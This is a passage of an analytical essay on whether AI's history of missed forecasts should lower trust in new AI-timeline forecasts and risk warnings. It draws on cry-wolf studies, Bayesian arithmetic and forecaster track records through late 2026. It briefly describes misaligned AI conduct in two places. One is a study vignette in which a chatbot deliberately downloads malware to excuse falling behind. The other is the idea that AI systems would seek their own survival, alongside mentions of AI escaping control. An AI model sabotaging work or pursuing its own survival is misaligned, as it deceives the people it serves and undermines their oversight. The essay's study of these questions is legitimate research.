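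*Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated November 30, 2025, relied on a similar denial. It called current models "narrow" and argued that progress was slowing, because yearly gains on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But test scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit, however fast the models are improving. Doubters have also made the opposite error of predicting too low a limit. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a leveling-off curve to internet use and predicted that it would stop at around 72 percent. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92 percent and still rising.

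The argument that human-level machines are remote is also weaker than it was. The mathematical results don't give a date, but they make "hundreds of years" hard to justify. Etzioni later proposed warning signs, which he called canaries. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, they included self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited language tests in which a program must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered those language tests. His list was a useful step because it set out in advance what should change a skeptic's mind.

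Two forms of doubt are better supported. First, success in mathematics is still limited evidence of how a machine would handle work with vague goals, as it was with the Logic Theorist. Second, economists have reasons to doubt that even very capable machines would transform society quickly. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and work by Daron Acemoglu and others on how one slow sector can hold back the rest. This economic doubt counts more against promises of sudden wealth than against warnings, since a machine could escape control long before the economy had reorganized around it.

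The philosophical argument that machines can't truly understand anything also still stands, because no test result could refute it. For the same reason, it sets no limit on what a machine can do, so it offers little reassurance.

Bender still maintains in her 2026 article that "artificial intelligence" names no coherent set of technologies and that the systems sold under that name are separate and purpose-built. Chess programs and speech recognizers were, but one language model can now translate, write software and prove theorems. That May, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) were still mocking a panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders.

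Other critics have shifted from asking whether the machines will work to asking who will control them. Haigh says that critics used to call AI empty hype and now call it all-powerful, biased and controlled by oligarchs. In MINT Lab's *Response to Statement on Existential Risk*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan answered the 2023 extinction statement by arguing that the danger comes from the people in a position to control AI. Their objection would hold even if superhuman machines were certain to arrive.

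The change of subject can bring back the problem Vinsel described. *Humanity in the Age of AI* dismisses superhuman machines as speculation but lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" among AI's observable harms. That figure is a forecast of what the technology will be able to do, so a consistent critic of hype would have to question it too.

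## What do experiments show about trust after failed forecasts and false alarms?

The credibility hypothesis depends on people trusting a warning less after hearing several false forecasts, even if the warning comes from someone else. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly with weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and soon learn which were wrong.

### False alarms in the laboratory

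The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* gives the best-known account of the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after earlier ones have proved false. Since the 1960s he had studied how false alarms change people's fear of an unpleasant event they can't avoid. Someone can get used to a danger while still expecting it, so a drop in fear doesn't necessarily mean a drop in belief. In a briefing note that cites Breznitz, the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act.

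LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured both trust and decisions. In a computer game, 388 students each managed a town's road maintenance for 60 winter nights, and the temperature fell below freezing on 18 of them. Each night, the student could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if it froze, so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. A decision aid advised the students, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt.

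| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 |

Students trusted the forecasts less when the aid gave more false alarms. The gap between the top and bottom rows is a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how much the students' ratings varied), a moderate effect. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first controlled experimental evidence they knew of for a significant cry wolf effect on weather decisions. But cutting false alarms slightly, from 64 to 60 percent, made no significant difference. The students who saw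 the fewest false alarms were among the least likely to follow the aid's advice, perhaps because the aid had missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

Even the best version of the aid was wrong more than half the time when it recommended salt. The experiment might have shown a larger effect if it had included a reliable aid for comparison.

Students who also saw the probability of freezing each night made better decisions, followed the advice more often and gave an average trust rating of 2.74, compared with 2.49 for students who saw only the advice. A forecast that gives a 25 percent chance of freezing doesn't look wrong when the night stays warm. I. J. Good's forecasts were partly protected from looking wrong because he gave ranges of dates, unlike Simon's "within ten years."

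An earlier experiment with a similar version of the game suggests that bad forecasts can hurt people's results even after the forecasts improve. Students who switched from inaccurate forecasts to better ones then fell short of the best possible average result by $169 a night, compared with $111 for students who started with the better ones. Tiredness or a shrinking budget might explain part of the difference.

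### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, in which no tornado touches down in the area during the warning. The proportion varies by area, so researchers can check whether people respond less to warnings where it is higher.

The economists Simmons and Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). In areas where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more, other things being equal. The economists counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

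In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimate that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher goes with about 18 percent lower odds of acting. If half the people in one county acted, about 45 percent would act in an otherwise similar county with the higher rate. The drop was steeper for taking shelter. Only 11 percent of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

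It also conflicts with much of the earlier research. Trainor and colleagues review studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes that found no cry wolf effect. Some of the disagreement may come from methods, because researchers have often asked people what they would do in a hypothetical emergency or what they remembered doing long ago.

The interviews also cast doubt on the usual explanation, that false alarms make people lose trust. Most of the counties had false alarm rates above 50 percent, yet about 65 percent of the people interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as only 1 or 2 out of 10. Their ratings also didn't predict whether they took action. If people barely noticed the false alarms, they probably didn't consciously lose trust because of them, and some other difference between the counties may explain the result. This is a problem for the credibility hypothesis,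 which requires people to have noticed failed AI forecasts, even though those were much less frequent and much less visible than the false alarms.

People can consciously lose trust in an alarm that keeps failing. Nautilus describes repeated false evacuation alarms in Carnation, Washington. One resident said, "I just don't trust it anymore." The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else there.

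### Failed dates and admitted mistakes

A warning with a fixed date resembles Simon's forecasts more than a tornado siren does. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a blog post about their work, they collected 79 forecasts going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 had passed their dates, and all 48 were wrong. Rode and Fischbeck argue that such forecasts can be counterproductive, but they did not test how the failures affected anyone's trust.

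Researchers found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty received less attention online. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did, so the most widely spread forecasts tended to be overconfident. If AI forecasts spread in the same way, the public would have heard more about Simon's ten-year forecast than about Good's margins of error.

A failed prediction can also leave people more alert to a danger. Iben Browning, a business consultant, gave a fifty-fifty chance of a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, on December 3, 1990. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, and no earthquake came. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making people in the region more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them. One episode can't establish a general effect, and the seismologists may have kept their credibility by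 disagreeing with him beforehand.

Forecasters can also respond to a failure by admitting it. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies with 702 participants, in which people trusted researchers more when the researchers criticized their own work and intended to improve it. The second study suggested that most of the difference came from lower trust in researchers who didn't criticize themselves. Simon may therefore have lost more trust by insisting that his 1957 predictions had succeeded than he would have by admitting that they had failed. But neither study was about missed forecasts.

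It is less clear that explaining a false alarm preserves people's willingness to act. About 41 percent of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35 percent described it as a warning without good cause, and some of them thought forecasters had lied. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they took protective action.

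### Does distrust spread to other people?

Most cry-wolf studies can't show whether Simon's failed forecasts would have made people trust Wiener less, because in those studies the failed warnings and the new one come from the same source.

Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether one offender's behavior changes people's opinion of others like it. In the first experiment, 720 people read about an assistant at work, either a person or a chatbot, that either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or followed normal procedure. People who read about the sabotage also thought worse of other assistants of the same kind, and the effect was about as strong for human assistants as for chatbots.

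In the second experiment, 684 people read about a named assistant, either a person or an AI, and then judged people and AI systems in general. A bad AI assistant still lowered their opinion of AI systems, but a bad human assistant didn't lower their opinion of people. Distrust of people therefore spread within a narrow group but not to everyone. By analogy, whether Simon's failures hurt Wiener's credibility might have depended on whether listeners saw both men as AI researchers or saw Wiener as a mathematician with his own views.

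Manoli and colleagues also describe research by Longoni and others that bears more directly on the hypothesis because it concerns mistakes rather than wrongdoing. In 13 experiments with over 3,000 people, an AI system's wrong decision about welfare benefits lowered participants' opinions of other AI systems more than a human official's mistake lowered their opinions of other officials.

But these experiments are about distrust of machines, while the hypothesis is about distrust of people who talk about machines. The two can have opposite effects. If someone hears that one chatbot sabotaged an office and concludes that all AI systems are untrustworthy, they have more reason to believe Wiener's warning.

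People sometimes reject a claim because of who is making it. In the experiments in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, accusing a scientist of past misconduct lowered belief in the scientist's claim as much as criticizing the evidence for it did. But misconduct is much more serious than getting the date of a forecast wrong, and the accusation was against the person making the claim, not a colleague.

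### Belief in AI risk

No published experiment appears to have reminded people of missed AI forecasts and then measured whether they believed a warning about AI. The closest large study is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three online experiments in 2024. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

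The items about the threat to humanity raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. So the public still responded to such warnings in 2024. The effect was small, though, and the experiments can't show whether it would have been larger without AI's history of failed forecasts. People remained more worried about present harms, and the warnings did not consistently reduce those worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this and other research, points out that warnings could draw funding or regulators' attention away from present harms even if they don't distract individuals.

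*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, provides little sign that failed forecasts have led AI researchers to strongly discount claims about superhuman machines. Researchers know more about the field's past than most people do, so a strong discount should show in their answers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

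Their expected dates also moved quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the year by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. If old disappointments were still making respondents cautious, new results could evidently overcome that caution. But the estimates depended heavily on wording. Asking when machines would automate all jobs, instead of when they would do most jobs as well as people, changed the expected date by more than 69 years.

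Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind experts' opinions by asking 111 AI experts to rate nine statements. Field used a language model to extract the statements from the most common objections and arguments in 42 earlier interviews. None of the nine mentions failed forecasts. The closest is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about," which someone could believe without knowing about the forecasts of 1957. This is evidence against the discount being a common conscious reason for experts' opinions, although people don't always know why they distrust something.

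In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, while 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, but believing AGI was too distant to worry about did not make them dismiss catastrophic risks altogether.

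Field suggests that skepticism may come mainly from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the experts, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Short readings about the dangers hardly changed anyone's opinion.

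One of Field's respondents reacted much as the credibility hypothesis predicts, distrusting a new forecast because it resembled an old one. After reading a forecast that extrapolated from growing computing power, this person compared it to the "bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used in his books." But the respondent objected to the method of extrapolation, not to a date that had passed.

### How to test the discount

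Research on sirens could overstate the effect of AI's missed forecasts. People in tornado country may hear several warnings a year and usually learn within an hour whether a tornado came. Simon's forecasts took ten years to fail, and many people had never heard of them. But the research could also understate the effect, because a missed AI forecast can make people doubt that anyone will ever build a superhuman machine, whereas nobody doubts that tornadoes exist after a false alarm.

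In a direct experiment, half the participants could read a short history of AI that included the founders' forecasts and their missed dates. The other half would read about the same programs and slow progress, without the forecasts. Any difference between the groups would then come from the broken forecasts rather than from learning that AI was difficult. Half of each group would next read a new dated forecast, and the rest would read a warning like Wiener's, both from a scientist who had made none of the earlier forecasts.

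Everyone would then estimate the chance that someone will build a superhuman machine within twenty years and, separately, the chance of disaster if someone does. A drop in the second estimate would show that distrust had spread from the timetable to the argument about danger.

Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups takes about 400 people in each. Testing whether the old forecasts reduce trust in new forecasts by that much more than they reduce trust in warnings would take about 3,100 people in all, less than a third of the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

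Participants today have used AI that works, so their answers would be a poor guide to opinion in the 1970s. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by repeating the experiment with a fictional technology whose developers had promised much and produced very little.

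## How much should missed forecasts lower belief in new ones?

A missed deadline can count against the forecaster, the timetable, or the idea that anyone can build the machine. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, trust in each should fall by a very different amount, though people often lower their trust in all three together. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

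### One missed deadline

Suppose a listener thinks human-level AI is as likely to be feasible as impossible, and hears a forecast that it will arrive within ten years. If it is impossible, the forecast is certain to miss. If it is feasible, the listener still gives it only a 5 percent chance of arriving that soon, so a miss has a probability of 0.95. When the ten years pass without the machine, Bayes' rule gives:

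P(feasible | miss) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

The belief barely moves because the listener expected a miss either way.

Trust in the forecaster falls much further. Suppose a reliable forecaster would miss such a deadline with probability 0.1 and an unreliable one with probability 0.95, and the listener starts with even odds on which kind this is:

P(reliable | miss) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

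The second result depends on how confident the forecaster was. Someone who says "within ten years" without giving a probability, as Simon did in 1957, seems nearly certain. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI surpassing people during 2027, but they later added a note that 2027 had only been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought the machine would probably come after 2027. If a reliable forecaster would miss a date like that 60 percent of the time, a miss lowers trust only from 50 percent to 39 percent.

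### Decades of misses

Each missed forecast should lower belief in feasibility only a little, but the effect accumulates. If the machine is feasible and has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each decade, the chance that it has not arrived after n decades is 0.95ⁿ. A listener who started with even odds should then assign feasibility a probability of 0.95ⁿ / (0.95ⁿ + 1). The table shows the result for this listener and for two who are more hopeful.

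| Chance of arrival in each decade, if feasible | Belief in feasibility after 1 decade | After 3 decades | After 6 decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 46% | 42% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 1.5% |

The six decades run from 1957 to 2017. The listener in the bottom row shared something like the founders' optimism and should have ended up almost sure that the machine was impossible. The listener in the top row never expected the machine soon and should have changed their view very little. John Pierce and Richard Bellman disbelieved the forecasts from the start, so they learned almost nothing about feasibility when the forecasts failed.

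Most people are unsure how soon a superhuman machine might arrive, as well as whether it is possible. Suppose a listener in 1957 gave a 50 percent chance that the machine was impossible, 25 percent that it was coming fast (a 50 percent chance per decade) and 25 percent that it was coming slowly (a 5 percent chance per decade). After six decades without it, the listener's belief in the fast timetable should have fallen from 25 percent to less than 1 percent, while belief in the slow one should have risen slightly, to 27 percent. Overall belief that the machine was possible should still be more than half of what it was in 1957.

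This calculation counts each decade without a machine once, however many people forecast one for it. If ten people forecast a machine for the 1970s, its absence is evidence about all ten forecasters but only one piece of evidence about feasibility. The calculation also assumes that success was equally likely in every decade. It was much less likely on the computers of the 1960s than on later ones, so the early misses should count for less.

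Progress in AI should raise belief. If the mathematical results of 2026 are five times as likely when human-level AI is feasible as when it is impossible, they raise the listener's probability that it is feasible from 27 to 65 percent. That more than offsets the effect of six decades of missed forecasts.

### Which forecasts to compare

Another way to judge a new forecast is to ask how often similar ones came true. The answer depends on which forecasts count as similar, a group that statisticians call the reference class.

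The founders' missed forecasts are limited evidence that a new date for human-level AI is almost worthless. Only about half a dozen people made the famous forecasts, and several of them overestimated how far heuristic search would go, so their misses are closer to one shared mistake than to several independent ones.

AI predictions are too varied to form a useful class. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions into types, then analyzes five well-known cases, including the plan for the Dartmouth summer project, Dreyfus's criticism and John Searle's argument about whether a program can understand anything. A single success rate for a work plan, a critique and a philosophical argument would mean very little.

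A larger class would contain all long-range technology forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a mostly unsuccessful attempt to learn from their record. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and usually nobody made a simple baseline forecast to compare theirs with. Many forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines," without saying whether a machine that could only play chess would count. Even the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert judgment, which avoided most of these problems, had few ten-year results when he published it in 2005.

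Forecasts based on measured trends have a better record. The magazine article that extended the rise in chess ratings in a straight line predicted 1997, the year Deep Blue won. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) about threats to humanity and related technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and that individual forecasters did no better on them than a rule that extended the current trend.

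But extending a trend predicts only the quantity that was measured. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that nobody knows what task length would show that AI could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would.

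Missed forecasts should only slightly lower belief in the part of a modern forecast of human-level AI that predicts next year's test scores. They should lower belief more in the step from those scores to a machine that can do all intellectual work, because Simon made a similar leap from a few programs to the whole range of human problems.

### How forecasters did from 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers after ChatGPT's release and found no bias toward early or late dates. The median estimate had been too early for six milestones and too late for six.

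Grace surveyed researchers again in the summer of 2022, and this time their forecasts were much less accurate. Machines reached nine milestones earlier than the median estimate, and none later. They had already reached a few of the nine when she asked. ChatGPT reached five of the others about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

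Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current date is. He compares this to "Platt's Law," the joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. The joke is named after Charles Platt, a writer whose complaint about AI enthusiasts Vernor Vinge mentioned in 1993. The predicted dates would have moved back by six years between the surveys if researchers always gave the same number of years, and not at all if they had fixed dates in mind. The median change was three years, halfway between the two.

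Superforecasters and experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament also underestimated AI's test results. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent probability to the results AI achieved on four mathematics and language tests, and experts had given 24.6 percent. One of these results was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3 percent. But both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tons and experts expected 0.60 million, while machines removed 0.01 million.

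In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzes the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. It finds no overall bias, but only because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters expected too little progress on AI tests and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They narrowly beat chance and did worse than Metaculus forecasters usually do. Prieto cautions that some questions had little to do with AI, such as those about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

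Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, scored 421 people who had predicted where several measures would stand at the end of that year:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
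| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusual. The organizers recruited most of them through a newsletter and social media, and half of the group expected machines that could do every job by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so the accuracy of a one-year forecast did not show who was right about the longer term.

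The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected machines to prove theorems worthy of top journals in 2066, and in the 2022 survey they expected this in 2037. AI did it in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

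### The case for a standing discount, and the case against

Some recent forecasts support a standing discount, a rule that treats every new AI date as too early. The unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five forecasts whose dates had passed by September 2026 and counts four as misses. The misses are Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and one by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. Five is a very small sample, and the site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

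*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative predictions was at about 65 percent of the forecast pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. They were grading their own work, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction that others can check.

People who stand to gain from excitement about AI still make many of the boldest forecasts, as they did in the 1960s. But company leaders' recent errors are much smaller than Simon's. Todd finds that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

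The case against always discounting new forecasts is that, since 2022, doing so would usually have made them less accurate. In early 2025, for example, Todd could not tell whether the faster AI progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued and he predicted too little progress. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

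If a forecaster has already chosen a later date to avoid sounding like Herbert Simon, a listener who adds several more years is correcting for the same optimism a second time.

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference where many people worried about AI, and he wrote an article for Vox suggesting that they were neglecting poverty and animal welfare in favor of speculation. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he was wrong. He had assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing if the danger were real. He was also biased against anything that sounded like futurism, since he thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist." He doesn't mention Simon or the other founders, so his account is evidence of a general distrust of bold forecasts, not of a reaction to particular misses. Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI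 risk, and that may affect how he remembers his earlier views.

He now trusts the people he met there much more, which carries a risk similar to that of discounting people's claims after missed forecasts. They were right that AI would matter, but that doesn't make them right about when it will surpass people or how dangerous it will be. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no connection between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks to humanity.

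### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

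The largest change came on November 10, 2026, in a forecast of "superhuman AI researchers," systems that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, giving a 50 percent chance that they would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect them in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

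Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80 percent of the speedup. The group calculated that AI's contribution was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 percent. So either the group had been much too cautious or METR's estimate is too high.

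Outsiders can't easily tell which. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how difficult it assumed the tests were. The public report also omits the evidence for the important conclusion that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speedup.

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for Defense One, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. A Nextgov/FCW article with the same headline reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 forecasters of 2025. She called the report the most important news about AI risk in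 years, but said only that it "naively" pointed to much earlier dates.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move closer but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also suspects that many forecasters revised their dates late, because the companies had been describing their own acceleration for months. If so, a sudden change in published dates reflects both new evidence and older evidence that forecasters had resisted.

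### What a calibrated discount looks like

Missed forecasts should lower belief in new ones only as much as the record justifies. For dates, this can be a lot, and the best guide is the forecaster's own recent record. If progress ran at 65 to 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, an event that the same people expect in 12 months should take 16 to 18. A forecast made in November 2026 for November 2027 then becomes one for spring 2028. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long as he predicted to come true, and applying that much harsher correction gives November 2030. Even then, the machine would arrive soon enough that its date would be no reason to ignore a warning about it.

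Forecasters have recently erred in both directions, so the range of dates should become wider as well as later. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it works only when superhuman machines arrive in 2027, or only when they don't.

Missed forecasts should only slightly lower belief that human-level machines are possible. In late 2026, AI's progress is much stronger evidence on that question than any missed date. Someone who still doubts that such machines are possible needs a reason that fits what AI can already do.

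Lowering belief in a new forecast because earlier ones failed is no substitute for examining its argument. METR's estimate rests mostly on tests with clear goals and checkable answers, while a company's research also involves choosing which problems are worth solving. AI may not speed up that work too, which is a good reason to doubt the dates for 2027. Simon's record doesn't help answer that question, and it can't settle whether people could control a superhuman machine.
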